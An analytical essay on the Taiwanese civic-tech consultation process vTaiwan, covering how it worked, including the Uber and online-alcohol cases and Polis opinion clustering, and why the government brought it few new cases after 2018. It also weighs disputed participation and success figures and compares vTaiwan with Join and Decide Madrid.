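# vTaiwan's decline after 2018 and the limits of non-binding public deliberation

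## How vTaiwan worked and where its influence came from, 2014 to 2016

vTaiwan is a Taiwanese consultation process that combines online opinion-gathering with face-to-face meetings on proposed national rules. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a decentralised civic-technology community, founded it at the end of 2014 at a cabinet minister's request and have run it ever since. It won praise abroad for its part in regulating the ride-hailing company Uber. Its results are non-binding, meaning that the government may lawfully ignore them. After 2018 the government brought it few new cases, though by then officials had carried some of its methods over to Join, a participation platform of their own.

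### Origins

In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade agreement with China that President Ma Ying-jeou's government was pushing through with almost no consultation. The protest, known as the Sunflower Movement, lasted about three weeks. Members of g0v built the communications that linked people inside the chamber with those outside, according to a European Democracy Hub case study of the community. Strangers also held organised policy discussions in the surrounding streets. Liz Barry argues in *vTaiwan* (2016) that the protesters had outdone the government at democratic discussion, and that politicians afterwards wanted to show goodwill.

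Jaclyn Tsai also had a more practical reason. She later told a talk show that whenever she worked on internet rules, people warned her that progress would take three to five years. Tsai had joined the government from IBM's Greater China group, where she was general counsel, and was now a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member who heads no ministry but can coordinate several. At a g0v hackathon in December 2014, she asked the volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally.

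The site opened in February 2015 with two topics, equity crowdfunding and the closely held company, a legal form meant to give start-ups an alternative to registering in the Cayman Islands, according to g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點*, a timeline that the volunteers kept. Discussion of the company case opened on 1 February, a public consultation followed on 12 March, and a working group formed five days later. The cabinet sent a draft act to parliament on 1 May, and parliament passed it in June. Most of these dates come from *à le gouvernement* (Tang 2015), a set of slides by Audrey Tang, the programmer who led the volunteers at the time. Barry counts about 200 suggestions in this case and about 20 people in the face-to-face meetings.

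vTaiwan's early work all ran on an ordinary web forum. The project helped change national law before it adopted Polis, the voting software that later made it famous, so its early influence must have come from something other than Polis.

### Four stages, and where officials could stop a case

*vTaiwan* (Al Nakhl, Scully and justintseng, 2021), an entry in a database of participation methods, divides the process into proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. g0v's *vTaiwan外媒採訪常見QA* (2018), a set of volunteers' answers to foreign journalists, explains who did the work.

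**Proposal.** A case needed a sponsor, normally a ministry. The financial regulator brought crowdfunding, and the economics ministry brought company law. Editors at the Science and Technology Law Institute, a government-affiliated body, rewrote the ministry's text in plain language, the ministry checked it, and g0v moderators posted it. In later years anyone at the volunteers' weekly meeting could suggest an issue, but it went ahead only if the relevant government body agreed to discuss it and vTaiwan's facilitators agreed to take it on. Officials could therefore end a case before the public had seen it. The volunteers also set conditions, listed in Tang's slides: the people mainly affected had to be internet users, the issue had to bear directly on a law or regulation, and it had to arrive without a preset solution.

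In the opinion stage, online discussion lasted at least thirty days. Moderators answered procedural queries within 24 hours, while the Institute and the sponsoring ministry each had seven days to answer questions in their field. Ministries posted under their own names and could call on one another in public. Organisers published background papers and a glossary, and sent stakeholders a questionnaire that asked, among other things, who else should receive it. Ministries with a fairly definite plan used the forum. For issues with no clear direction, such as Uber, the volunteers used Polis to find out what people thought needed to be settled.

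In the reflection stage, stakeholders, scholars and officials then met in person at a live-streamed meeting, with a facilitator who had no stake in the outcome. The facilitator met the government body beforehand, which gave officials some say over the scope of the discussion. In the forum-based cases, a working group drew up specific recommendations, and the ministry had to respond to them seven days after each meeting.

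In the legislation stage, the ministry decided whether to write another draft or stop. If it stopped, it had to answer each specific recommendation in writing, and the Institute published the answers. The result became a guideline, a regulation or a bill, and a bill still needed approval from the cabinet and parliament. A bill on online alcohol sales, drafted from vTaiwan's suggestions in 2016, did not become law.

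### How Polis groups voters

Polis shows participants short statements written by other participants, one at a time, and lets them agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement. The software records how each person voted on each statement and places people with similar voting records close together on a map. Clusters on the map are the opinion groups. Participants don't declare a side, and the software needs no information about who they are.

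The grouping changes what counts as agreement. If 56% of voters are in one group and 43% in another, a statement that everyone in the first group supports and everyone in the second rejects has a majority, but on Polis it counts as a point of division. Rough consensus, the broad agreement that vTaiwan passed on to officials, needs support in both groups. According to the instructions on vTaiwan's Uber poll, *UberX 自用車載客*, the aim was to find distinct groups and the opinions they shared, not to count how many people took each side.

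Under the same instructions, each new statement was to stand alone and begin with "I feel", and it did not need to answer anyone. Polis has no reply button. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Tang says that without replies there is far less motivation "for trolls to troll". The lack of replies also means that a participant who dislikes a statement can only vote against it or write a better one, and a new statement does well only if people from the other group will accept it.

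Barry's essay overstates what Polis is by calling it a neural network. In a conversation transcribed in Tseng and Tang (2018), Tang says that Polis is not deep learning and that it automates a job a human facilitator would otherwise do, using a method that can be explained to people.

On the old forum, three volunteers moderated full time, and a consultation typically drew only tens of people. With Polis, Barry reports, participation rose a hundredfold and the opening phase no longer needed moderators.

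### The Uber case

UberX let people without a professional licence carry paying passengers in their own cars. The transport ministry considered this an illegal taxi service and was fighting Uber in court. Tang has said that vTaiwan's existing process did not work for the dispute because its legitimacy depended on every domestic stakeholder joining the working group. The volunteers therefore put the question to an open poll first, from 17 July to 15 August 2015.

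Two groups soon appeared. A typical statement from one was that Taipei should cancel Uber's company registration, and from the other, that the writer preferred Uber even when the street was full of taxis. MIT Technology Review reports that the anti-Uber group was about twice the size of the other. Tang's slides are better evidence because they were made within weeks of the vote, and they show 45% against Uber and 54% for it, then 43% and 56%. They also show that the two groups persisted. Meanwhile, the number of statements that both would support grew.

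MIT Technology Review counts seven such statements at the end. Tang's slides give the text of six:

- The government should regulate transport fairly and not protect vested interests.
- Uber must show convincingly how it will pay tax in Taiwan.
- UberX cars should display their registration and the driver's licence and details, as taxis do.
- Transport, like food and medicine, needs stricter checks than other platform services.
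- Private passenger cars should be registered, limited to two shifts a day and carry extra passenger insurance.
- A driver for hire may join several fleets and platforms.

About 3,000 people took part, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, but far fewer voted on any one statement. Uber ran its own analysis of the data, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, which vTaiwan hosts. In it, 92% of 555 voters wanted UberX cars to carry passenger insurance. But 81% of people who had used Uber said UberX's existing protections were good enough to let it operate, against 34% of those who had not. Nearly everybody on Polis agreed on some conditions for such a service, but they remained about as divided as before on whether to allow UberX as it stood.

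The face-to-face meeting took place on 27 August. The ministry, Uber and the fleet Taiwan Taxi each presented a response to the poll. The ministry held to its position, and its official regarded UberX as an unlicensed taxi business with smarter cars. One participant asked repeatedly which insurer provided the NT$20 million of cover that Uber advertised. Uber's representatives had not brought the policy and promised to send it to Tsai's office.

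The parties also bargained. According to Shareable, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the ministry. A taxi drivers' association said it would work with Uber's taxi service on terms acceptable to both, and Taiwan Taxi offered to improve its service in exchange for being allowed to vary its prices with demand.

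Uber was slow to honour these undertakings. Tang later summed up the consensus as tax, displayed registration and insurance, and conceded that UberX "did not yet meet these promises". *Executive Yuan urges Uber to pay taxes* (Liao, 2016) reported that Tsai was still publicly demanding in March 2016 that Uber pay tax and take responsibility for accidents. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the consensus points. Barry lists four: taxis need not be yellow; high-end taxis booked by app may operate if they do not undercut metered fares; the app must show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and customer ratings; and operators must report each ride for tax.

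The transport ministry's rules for "diversified taxis" followed in October. According to the Taipei Times (2016), these taxis could take only booked passengers, had to give them the driver's registration number and an estimated price, and could not charge less than an ordinary taxi. The ministry also said it would keep pursuing unlicensed Uber cars. In December parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, about $780,000, in an amendment that Fortune (2016) described as targeting Uber. A higher court had already, in February 2016, reversed a November 2015 judgment that stopped the ministry from banning Uber outright, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). Uber eventually returned as a legal service, and according to Tang it now runs as a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the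 metered fare.

The poll contributed part of the October rules. By August 2015 its six statements already covered displayed driver details, registration and tax, but not the price floor or the end of compulsory yellow paint. A price floor protects taxi drivers, so it probably came from the talks or from the ministry, which had told the August meeting that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis. Taiwan Taxi asked for demand-based pricing at that meeting, and Tang says taxis later received it. The October rules do not include the idea of registered private cars working two shifts a day.

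Polis supplied an agenda that neither side had written and evidence that some demands had support on both sides. Ministers and negotiators got Uber to produce an insurance policy and got a ministry official to attend, which Polis could not do. Courts and fines gave Uber a strong reason to accept the terms.

### Three meanings of "binding"

Barry writes that Tsai offered g0v "binding consultation" in December 2014, with government decisions bound by the popular will expressed on the platform. But vTaiwan's results were never legally binding. No statute required a ministry to follow a consensus, and a minister without portfolio could not have committed parliament to one.

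A weaker commitment is for the government to adopt the results or explain why it won't. Barry describes vTaiwan's last stage this way, and Al Nakhl and colleagues say the process forces the government to choose between the two. The written answers that ministries owed at the end of a case fit this description. But the requirement came from vTaiwan's own procedure and applied only to ministries that had already agreed to take part. The volunteers could not penalize a ministry that answered badly or late.

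vTaiwan rested on something narrower still, a minister's personal promise to get officials to take part. In Tsai's first-person account, the volunteers set the rules of discussion and she would "make sure" that ministries answered any question within seven days. For Uber, Tang describes a guarantee that the ministries, the company and the taxi trade would meet for two hours and work through the agenda that the public had set. Together, these promises covered attendance and replies, but not what the government would decide.

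In g0v's answers to journalists, Billy Lin, a volunteer who had moderated the forum, credits vTaiwan's successes to Tsai's political power. She could halt a bill she cared about, send it to vTaiwan, take the recommendations back into the administrative process and use her authority to get them through. Lin adds that the cases therefore tended to reflect her own concerns.

The arrangement outlasted Tsai's term. The government ratified the Uber points three days after the change of administration that ended it, and Barry reports that in July 2016 the new premier told officials from several ministries that every major national question should go through a process like vTaiwan's. This commitment again rested on an office-holder's word, given at an internal meeting and not backed by law.

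## Weaknesses visible while the government still used it, 2016 to 2018

### Online alcohol sales

Taiwanese law banned selling alcohol online, by mail or through any other channel where sellers could not verify the buyer's age (Yang, *Taiwan Regulations Loosened for Purchasing Alcohol Online*, 2016). Around 2011 the finance ministry decided to allow online sales. It opened talks with alcohol merchants, e-commerce companies and social groups that feared children would buy liquor. According to MIT Technology Review, the parties were still talking past each other in late 2015.

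The online alcohol sales case reached vTaiwan in early March 2016. vTaiwan's *Online conference Part 10 titled “Online Alcohol” is scheduled for March 31st* (2016) invited ministries, scholars, experts, social network users and the cabinet's youth advisers to a live-streamed meeting, and asked the public to vote on Polis. It said the discussion would focus on allowing online sales on a trial basis, which online retailers and alcohol companies had repeatedly suggested. The volunteers' rules required an issue to arrive without a preset solution, but the ministry had largely settled on one, and the main open question was which safeguards to attach.

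About 450 people took part. They recommended that only a few platforms and distributors sell alcohol online, and that buyers pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores. On 28 April the cabinet approved a draft amendment along these lines. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, said that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" once the two sides saw each other's ideas. But the volunteers' timeline, *vTaiwan 議題盤點*, lists the finance ministry's tax department as the source of the draft, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from participants.

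Two days after the cabinet's decision, a child-welfare group objected in Liberty Times' *反對政府開放網路販酒* (2016). It argued that credit cards would not keep minors out, because a 15-year-old can hold a supplementary card and the payment system cannot read the holder's age. Convenience stores looked no safer, since 79% of the chain stores that a consumer foundation checked in 14 cities and counties in 2013 sold alcohol to minors illegally. Credit cards and convenience stores were two of the three safeguards that vTaiwan's participants had recommended. Child safety had also caused the original deadlock, so the agreement was narrower than Megill suggests. Either the group stayed out of the poll or its objections did not prevail there.

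Tsai Ing-wen became president on 20 May 2016, and the new administration withdrew every bill awaiting parliament's approval. Observers thought she wanted an agenda distinct from the previous government's. The alcohol bill was among those withdrawn and was not reintroduced. A December 2017 amendment to the same act changed only Articles 57 and 59, according to Taipei City Government's *菸酒管理法* (2017).

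Nobody had to explain this outcome to the participants, because vTaiwan's procedure required a written answer only from a ministry that rejected recommendations, and the finance ministry had accepted them. The Uber consensus survived the same change of government, probably because the transport ministry could carry it out by regulation without a vote in parliament. The mass withdrawal doesn't explain why the government took no action on the alcohol bill for the next two years, when it could have sent the same text back at any time.

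Some accounts still present the case as a success. Liz Barry's essay *vTaiwan*, written three months after the change of government, says the process overcame a six-year deadlock. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists the "resolution of a disagreement" over alcohol sales among vTaiwan's achievements. The participants may have resolved their disagreement, but the law on online alcohol sales did not change.

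### Five months without a sponsoring minister

Jaclyn Tsai left the cabinet in May 2016, and Audrey Tang did not join until October. In between, no minister had the job of getting officials to answer questions and attend meetings.

Tang credits legislators with keeping vTaiwan alive. Several asked the new premier in parliament whether important matters would still go through a process like it. Barry records one of these questions, from June 2016, about rewriting company law. The premier endorsed vTaiwan-like consultation the following month. Tang argues that open government helps opposition parties most, so they will press any cabinet that backs away from it, and that a cabinet that dismissed vTaiwan as its predecessor's project would not have convinced anyone.

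The timing fits this account but doesn't prove that the questions caused the endorsement. Some work continued without a minister. In August 2016 vTaiwan opened online discussions on a fintech sandbox, which lets companies test financial services under relaxed rules, and on the registration of companies' foreign names. Meanwhile, Tang and two other outside advisers were training civil servants in public participation, starting with 37 people who would then teach others.

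vTaiwan could keep going for a few months without a sponsor. But pressure from legislators did more to protect the consultation process than its results. The premier endorsed more consultation, while the alcohol bill stayed withdrawn.

### The criticisms of 2018

By August 2018 some of the people closest to vTaiwan were criticising it in public. Jason Hsu, a former activist who had helped create it and was now an opposition legislator, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a tiger without teeth", because the government did not have to heed it. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, had introduced fellow open-source organisers to Polis before vTaiwan adopted it. Kao warned that if officials ignored recommendations, as they had on alcohol, people might see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

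Wu Min Hsuan, who took part in the 2014 occupation of parliament, considered the experiment valuable but said "it needs real power". He blamed a lack of political will. Karen Yu, a legislator for the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, said vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the administration and had at times come "close to death".

Yu's remark is the strongest evidence of neglect, since a member of the governing party had little reason to exaggerate it. Hsu was right about the law, but requiring ministries to adopt or answer recommendations would not have saved the alcohol bill. The cabinet had already adopted the recommendations, but the bill failed because a new cabinet controls its own legislative agenda, and a consultation rule would probably not change that.

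*CrowdLaw for Congress* (Noveck, Dinesh and colleagues, 2020) describes Decide Madrid, a city platform that, unlike vTaiwan, places a formal duty on government to respond. If a proposal wins the support of 1% of residents over 16 and then a majority in a second vote, the city council must review it within 30 days and publish its reasons. Users had submitted more than 21,000 proposals, but only two reached the 1% threshold, and the city enacted none. The high threshold accounts for much of this, as does a ban on officials giving feedback on proposals. Still, vTaiwan produced some legislation without a duty to respond.

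*A comparative analysis of Decide Madrid and vTaiwan* (Tseng, 2020), which draws on fieldwork inside both governments, concludes that citizens' influence through either platform depended on how much legitimacy and how many resources the government gave their decisions afterwards. That is closer to Wu's diagnosis than to Hsu's. Kao's worry about credibility also applies well beyond Taiwan. Beth Noveck, director of the Governance Lab at New York University, said that most such projects are not binding and therefore struggle to win citizens' trust, but considered Taiwan's "far more institutionalized" than the others.

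### Pensions, labour and the restriction to digital issues

Kao and Wu also objected that the government kept pension reform off vTaiwan, and Kao said the same of labour reform. These were among the most contentious issues of Tsai Ing-wen's first term and affected far more people than crowdfunding did. Kao argued that using vTaiwan for them would have built its credibility. Most Taiwanese had little reason to notice vTaiwan as long as it handled only digital issues.

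The restriction predated Tsai Ing-wen's government. In July 2014, before g0v was involved, Jaclyn Tsai invited each ministry to propose at least one case about cyberspace. The volunteers also kept to this restriction. According to their timeline, they left a discussion of the law governing lawyers, proposed by a judicial reform group, off the site because it had no direct connection to technology law. But the new premier endorsed a much wider use in July 2016, and Barry reported that summer that vTaiwan was expanding into other fields. The administration can fairly be blamed for not following through.

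Tang replies that vTaiwan is meant for emergent issues, which only a handful of early adopters have encountered. In Tang's view, the process works better the less ministers and legislators know about a topic, because its purpose is to find out what the problem is. Elected representatives can then develop and approve a solution. By this standard, pension reform is a poor candidate because parties and interest groups already have firm positions on it.

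The argument fits crowdfunding and the fintech sandbox. It fits alcohol sales less well, because the finance ministry had spent about four years on the question and knew who opposed whom. Uber was also already fighting the transport ministry in court. These were vTaiwan's two most famous cases, and both were stand-offs between known opponents, so officials' ignorance can't be the only condition for success.

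In the European Democracy Hub case study, Ming-sho Ho points out that the deadlocks civic technology helped to resolve mostly concerned the internet. For disputes that follow ideological and party divisions, such as those over pensions, working hours, same-sex marriage or energy, Ho sees "simply no technical solution". Ho's explanation fits the record better than Tang's, because neither Uber nor online alcohol sales had become a party dispute. It is still untested, since the government did not put pensions or labour reform on vTaiwan.

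The closest thing to a test took place on Join, the government's own platform. More than 10,000 people voted on a petition to introduce caning for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. At first, some supported caning, some opposed it, and others thought it was too mild. The statements they eventually agreed on were about prevention, such as alcohol locks for cars. This was useful, but it didn't resolve whether to introduce caning. A poll on pensions might likewise have found much common ground without settling whose pension to cut.

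### 26 cases, 80 percent and 200,000 people

In August 2018, vTaiwan's website reported 26 cases and stated that 80 percent had led to "decisive government action". Other writers repeated both figures but changed what they meant.

Noveck and colleagues wrongly describe the 26 cases as "26 pieces of national legislation". The alcohol bill never became law, the crowdfunding case ended in a regulator's rule, and a case on government data ended in a set of licensing principles. When researchers asked Tang about the number in 2020, Tang said that a few items had moved from draft to passage in parliament but that the total had not changed, whereas a count of enacted laws would have risen.

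The 80 percent figure probably comes from the volunteers' timeline, which records that vTaiwan had discussed 19 topics by January 2017 and that 16 of them, or 84 percent, had contributed to decisive government action. For the rate to have stayed above 80 percent with 26 cases, at least five of the seven newer cases must also have led to action. Alternatively, the volunteers may have carried the old percentage forward.

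The timeline does not define "decisive". Noveck and colleagues list guidelines, policies and official statements among the possible outcomes of a case, often with a point-by-point explanation of why there will be no law. Even the alcohol case could qualify, since the cabinet sent parliament a bill. Al Nakhl and colleagues make a stronger claim in their database entry *vTaiwan*, writing that the government has "executed" over 80 percent of vTaiwan's proposals. But a single case contained many proposals, and a ministry could act on some and drop the rest, as the transport ministry did with Uber.

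Even a high rate of action would be weak evidence of vTaiwan's influence, because a case went ahead only if a government body agreed to it, and ministries usually supplied the draft. According to the timeline, civil society had not directly written a draft as of mid-2017. Ministries that already intended to change a rule might well have done so without vTaiwan. A draft that changed because of what participants wrote is better evidence. For example, the limits on how much money a crowdfunding campaign could raise came from users' suggestions, according to the timeline. The amount of consultation also varied. The fintech sandbox became law, but vTaiwan skipped the face-to-face stage because there was pressure to legislate at once.

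The claim that 200,000 people had taken part in vTaiwan is even less well supported. MIT Technology Review and Noveck and colleagues both make it, but Al Nakhl and colleagues give 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020 and note that many people on the list were not active. They also cite a 2017 Nesta study, which reported that between 350 and 2,300 people joined each Polis discussion. If all 26 cases had drawn 2,300 people and nobody had joined twice, the total would be about 60,000.

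Barry's average of about 1,000 people per issue would give a total of 26,000. Even that is probably too high, because the early forum cases drew far fewer people and a group from g0v voted in most of the polls, so its members would be counted more than once. The total could approach 200,000 if it included viewers, since Barry estimates an audience of around 20,000 per issue for live broadcasts by vTaiwan and a related talk show, *Talk to Taiwan*, but viewers did not necessarily contribute to the discussion.

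Even for Uber, the best-documented case, published participation figures differ. Noveck and colleagues report 925 voters on Polis. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes in *Sorting a Public*. *The Join platform & vTaiwan*, a 2022 assessment by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives more than 4,500. The gap probably comes partly from counting at different dates and partly from counting visitors as voters.

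Few of the favourable accounts are independent of vTaiwan. In their case study, Noveck and colleagues took the 80 percent figure from a slide deck by a legal consultant in Tang's office, and they thank Tang for editorial help. Al Nakhl and colleagues rely heavily on that case study.

The most cited academic source has a similar problem. *vTaiwan: An Empirical Study of Open Consultation Process in Taiwan* is a working paper that Yu-Tang Hsiao, Shu-Yang Lin, Audrey Tang and two co-authors posted in July 2018. It describes the project's background, stages and software, then follows UberX as a case study. It acknowledges "limitations and challenges" in general terms and presents vTaiwan as a model still under revision. Tang was by then the minister responsible for vTaiwan, and Lin had co-founded Tang's office and helped to compile the volunteers' timeline. The paper is a good guide to how the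 organisers understood their process. But a study of one successful case, written by people who ran the process, can't establish how often it worked or whether an ordinary consultation would have done as well.

### Who took part, and whether it mattered

Participants selected themselves, and organisers found many of them through people they already knew. Al Nakhl and colleagues report that organisers recruited through ministries' contacts, g0v's own circle, the mailing list, stakeholders' suggestions and paid advertising (mostly on social media). Such recruitment finds people with a strong interest in a topic, but Al Nakhl and colleagues think it probably missed poorer and less educated people and marginalised communities.

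Internet access was part of the difficulty, but Bertelsmann Stiftung puts more weight on vTaiwan's process, whose several stages and tools favoured educated people who were comfortable with technology. Join, with its simple petitions, attracted an older and less technical public. Internet access was clearly widespread. Noveck and colleagues report that 85 percent of Taiwanese were online and 90 percent were on Facebook, though the second figure can only be a share of internet users.

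The size of the bias is hard to establish. Polis can run without identifying its users, and when researchers asked Tang in 2020 about the demographics of participation, Tang described partnerships with the media and gave no breakdown. In Estonia, according to Noveck and colleagues, the organisers of the Rahvakogu consultation found that the online stage had attracted mostly educated, wealthier men, so they added a second stage with a random sample of the population. vTaiwan's standard process did not include a random sample.

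There is a reasonable case for not using a random sample. vTaiwan consulted stakeholders, whom Noveck and colleagues define as people affected by an issue or knowledgeable about it. A random sample of Taiwanese adults would have included very few people who had ever tried to raise money through equity crowdfunding. A regulator drafting rules for it mainly needs to hear about problems it has overlooked, and one well-informed person can point those out. The exact balance of opinion also matters less on Polis than in an ordinary poll, because rough consensus requires support from every large group, however their sizes compare.

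This last point depends on the groups being real. Moats and Tseng compared the votes in the Uber poll with the wording of the comments and the order in which they appeared. The software had sorted everyone into a camp for Uber and a camp against it, but the comments suggested more nuanced positions and more room for dialogue. A plot by Polis's creators shows the voters as one broad spread with two poles and no obvious gap between them. Which statements count as shared depends partly on where the software divides that spread. Moderators also had some influence, since they could add opening statements and reword or remove participants' statements.

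The defence also fails when the process is presented as the voice of the nation. Barry writes of "rational deliberation on a national scale", but only about 1,000 self-selected people took part in each issue. A stakeholder consultation can work without a representative sample, but every affected group has to take part, because Polis cannot show disagreement from people who never voted. In the consultation on alcohol sales, children were most at risk, and a group that spoke for them rejected the result two days after the cabinet approved it.

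## Why new government cases nearly stopped, 2018 to 2023

### The count stops at 26

vTaiwan's tally went from 19 topics in January 2017 to 26 cases in August 2018, and was still 26 when Audrey Tang spoke to Beth Noveck and a colleague, Dane Gambrell, in January 2020, according to a transcript on archive.tw. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of a 2024 book that Tang co-wrote, puts it at 28.

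vTaiwan took on about ten topics or cases a year until January 2017, four or five a year until August 2018, and then two in more than five years. The volunteers may have counted "topics" and "cases" slightly differently, but the downward trend is clear, and it began before 2018, around the time Tang replaced Jaclyn Tsai as the sponsoring minister.

Officials were still working with vTaiwan in mid-2018. In *vTaiwan*, the volunteers' chat log for that July, a volunteer lists 12 government bodies, including the police, tax and health-insurance authorities, invited to a meeting for a project on how agencies use one another's data. A counsellor from the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, was due at a volunteer meeting two weeks later. The volunteers were also comparing rival drafts of a law against sharing intimate images without consent.

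By January 2020 Tang could name only one current case, on electric scooters. Taipei, which has dedicated bicycle lanes, wanted to classify e-scooters as electric bicycles. Cities without such lanes leaned towards treating them as motor scooters, so the classification had to be settled nationally. The stakeholders had reached an agreement, but it had not yet led to a regulation. Gambrell asked whether there was a newer story than Uber and online alcohol sales. Tang called e-scooters an "OK story" and moved on to other programmes.

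The volunteers were still active. On 1 March 2020 they held a workshop on the government's plan for more open government, then wrote up their recommendations. But the National Development Council had asked the public for comments, and vTaiwan responded as any other group might, without having been asked to run the consultation.

### Electronic identity cards

The government's plan for electronic identity cards seemed suited to vTaiwan because it involved technology and affected the whole population. According to Hioe (2020), the NT$3.3 billion contract to make the cards went out in June 2019, and the interior ministry sent the plan to the cabinet that August without holding public hearings. Human rights and open-source groups objected to the lack of hearings and outside experts. Five months later, Tang named e-scooters as the only current case, so the government had not brought the card plan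 to vTaiwan.

C.L. Kao, the g0v co-founder who in 2018 wanted vTaiwan to handle pensions and labour reform, took up the cards in the summer of 2020. One of the remedies in Kao's slides on accountability (2020) is a consultation process written into law.

In January 2021 Premier Su Tseng-chang reportedly told ruling-party legislators over lunch that the government would postpone the cards until it had settled the security and legal problems. Days later, according to the Taipei Times, Tang said in an interview that preparations were continuing, and several groups asked whether the government had really postponed anything. The critics had apparently won a delay, but had learned of it second-hand and could not be sure what it covered. A vTaiwan case would at least have put the ministry's answers in writing.

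### Hsu's verdict and Noveck's reassessment

In 2023, former legislator Jason Hsu told the Daily Beast that vTaiwan "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018". He added that legislators did not take it seriously because the government did not have to adopt its recommendations. Hsu had been a critic for years and had sat in opposition, but the case count supports his account of how little the government used vTaiwan. The one case Tang could name, on e-scooters, had not led to a rule when Tang described it.

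In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck responded that the article confirmed a long-held fear that early success had not led to lasting impact or to institutionalisation, meaning a basis in law, budget or official routine. In 2018 Noveck had told MIT Technology Review that Taiwan's experiment was far more institutionalised than others. The change of mind carries some weight because Noveck had held vTaiwan up as a model. The post still repeats the claim of 26 pieces of national legislation, but Tang, in a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, counts half a dozen laws, plus some regulations.

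Noveck argues that disappointing results like vTaiwan's are common, and compares vTaiwan with Decide Madrid. The Spanish platform attracted almost half a million sign-ups, but sign-ups later fell sharply. From 2015, it received 28,000 proposals, one of which became policy. The GovLab, Noveck's research group, also counts one success.

The two platforms failed at different stages. Anyone in Madrid could make a proposal, and nearly all proposals failed for lack of support. vTaiwan took only cases that officials had accepted, so comparing the platforms' success rates would favor vTaiwan. Madrid's politicians had also promised more. Democracy Technologies reports that the city government under Mayor Manuela Carmena planned to carry out every proposal that won support from more than 2 percent of residents and then passed a public consultation. The city later lowered the percentage. A strong promise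 to act on results evidently doesn't guarantee that a platform will produce many results.

### The duty to respond that never became law

Hsu's explanation can't by itself account for why cases stopped, because the government had no legal duty to follow vTaiwan in 2015 either, when about ten cases a year were arriving. But the lack of a duty does explain how a ministry that lost interest could stop bringing cases without rejecting anything in public.

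In an undated set of answers on g0v's shared documents site, one volunteer writes that vTaiwan opened more room for dialogue with the government. But the volunteer says it has had only a limited effect on public trust, because it basically cannot make those in power answer or act on the results.

The Digital Communications Act, a bill that came out of vTaiwan, might have changed this. Tang said in January 2020 that one line in it empowered citizen-led forums on issues that cut across ministries, and obliged the cabinet to respond to them. Tang described this as turning the "binding power" that Tsai and then Tang had held personally into a legal requirement.

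Tang describes a duty to reply, and the cabinet could still have replied with a refusal. But the clause might have kept cases coming. If citizens could have convened a forum themselves and still been owed a reply, a ministry could not have ended a case by declining to take part. The effect would have depended largely on which forums qualified.

Parliament did not pass the bill, for what Tang called "a very technical reason". The bill gave responsibility to the cabinet as a whole, but President Tsai Ing-wen had promised to create a digital ministry or council in her second term, so the wording was out of date. That explains redrafting the clause better than it explains dropping the bill, since naming a different responsible body is a small amendment. Tang expected the law creating the new body to come first, and its minister then to give vTaiwan's powers a legal basis. Tang also thought that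 all four main parties were in favour.

Tang had predicted that the new minister would fix the lack of any mandate for government responses to vTaiwan. Tang became that minister when the ministry opened in August 2022, but the mandate does not seem to have followed. A month later, Bertelsmann Stiftung still listed the government's ability to refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan among its limitations. Hsu made his complaint the following year. The strongest evidence is in Plurality, which Tang co-wrote and which lists the missing mandate among vTaiwan's problems.

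### A sponsoring minister who waited to be asked

Gambrell asked Tang how vTaiwan would survive without Tang. Tang replied that the process would keep its force as long as a "horizontal minister", one who works across ministries, was willing to call in the right officials. But new cases nearly stopped even though Tang had held such a post since October 2016, so while vTaiwan may well have needed a sponsoring minister, having one was not enough.

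Tsai and Tang used the post differently. Tsai had asked every ministry for cases and sent bills she cared about to vTaiwan. Tang described the job as making sure officials turned up if the volunteers wanted them. Tang went to perhaps one meeting in ten, and had handed over the passwords when joining the government.

This restraint kept a minister from running the volunteers' project, but it also removed their main source of cases. The volunteers could ask Tang to summon an official, but they could not make a ministry bring them a draft law, and Tang did not see finding draft laws for them as part of the job.

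Some of the fall may have been unrelated to either minister. Tsai's request in 2014 probably brought in a backlog of internet questions that ministries had put off for years, and once vTaiwan had worked through it, no later minister could have kept up the same pace. But the government still had suitable topics, as the identity cards show.

Tang's move in 2022 may have made matters worse, because Tang went from coordinating several ministries to leading one. By Tang's own test, vTaiwan then needed someone else in the cabinet to take over the coordinating role. But it had already been short of government cases for about four years.

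### Join, participation officers and sandboxes

While vTaiwan's case count stayed flat, the government expanded its own channels for public participation. The agencies concerned must give a reasoned reply to any petition that gains 5,000 supporters on Join, the platform the government opened in 2015. Each ministry also has participation officers, civil servants named to handle public participation. The officers choose two cases a month by vote and work through them with the people affected. Tang called this process "largely vTaiwan-inspired", except that most of the facilitators are career officials.

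The officers had handled 60 cases by January 2020. At two a month, they would have started in about the middle of 2017 and passed vTaiwan's total of 26 in the summer of 2018, when vTaiwan's count stopped rising. The pace was probably less regular, but the timing fits the idea that the officers' process replaced vTaiwan.

Join also reached far more people. Tang put its visitors at over 10 million, in a country of 23 million, and Plurality gives an average of 11,000 a day. Most visitors only browsed, but people had filed 13,853 proposals by June 2022, of which 289 reached the threshold, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. That is about 2 percent, compared with almost none in Madrid. The main reason is surely that Join required only 5,000 people, roughly 0.02 percent of Taiwan's population, which is a far lower threshold than Madrid's.

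Petitioners could also raise subjects that vTaiwan never touched, such as high school start times. One group of businesswomen wanted to end restrictions on menstrual cups, including a ban on online sales. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, compared Taiwan's law with other countries' and questioned what should count as a medical device. The authorities approved their proposal in March 2017.

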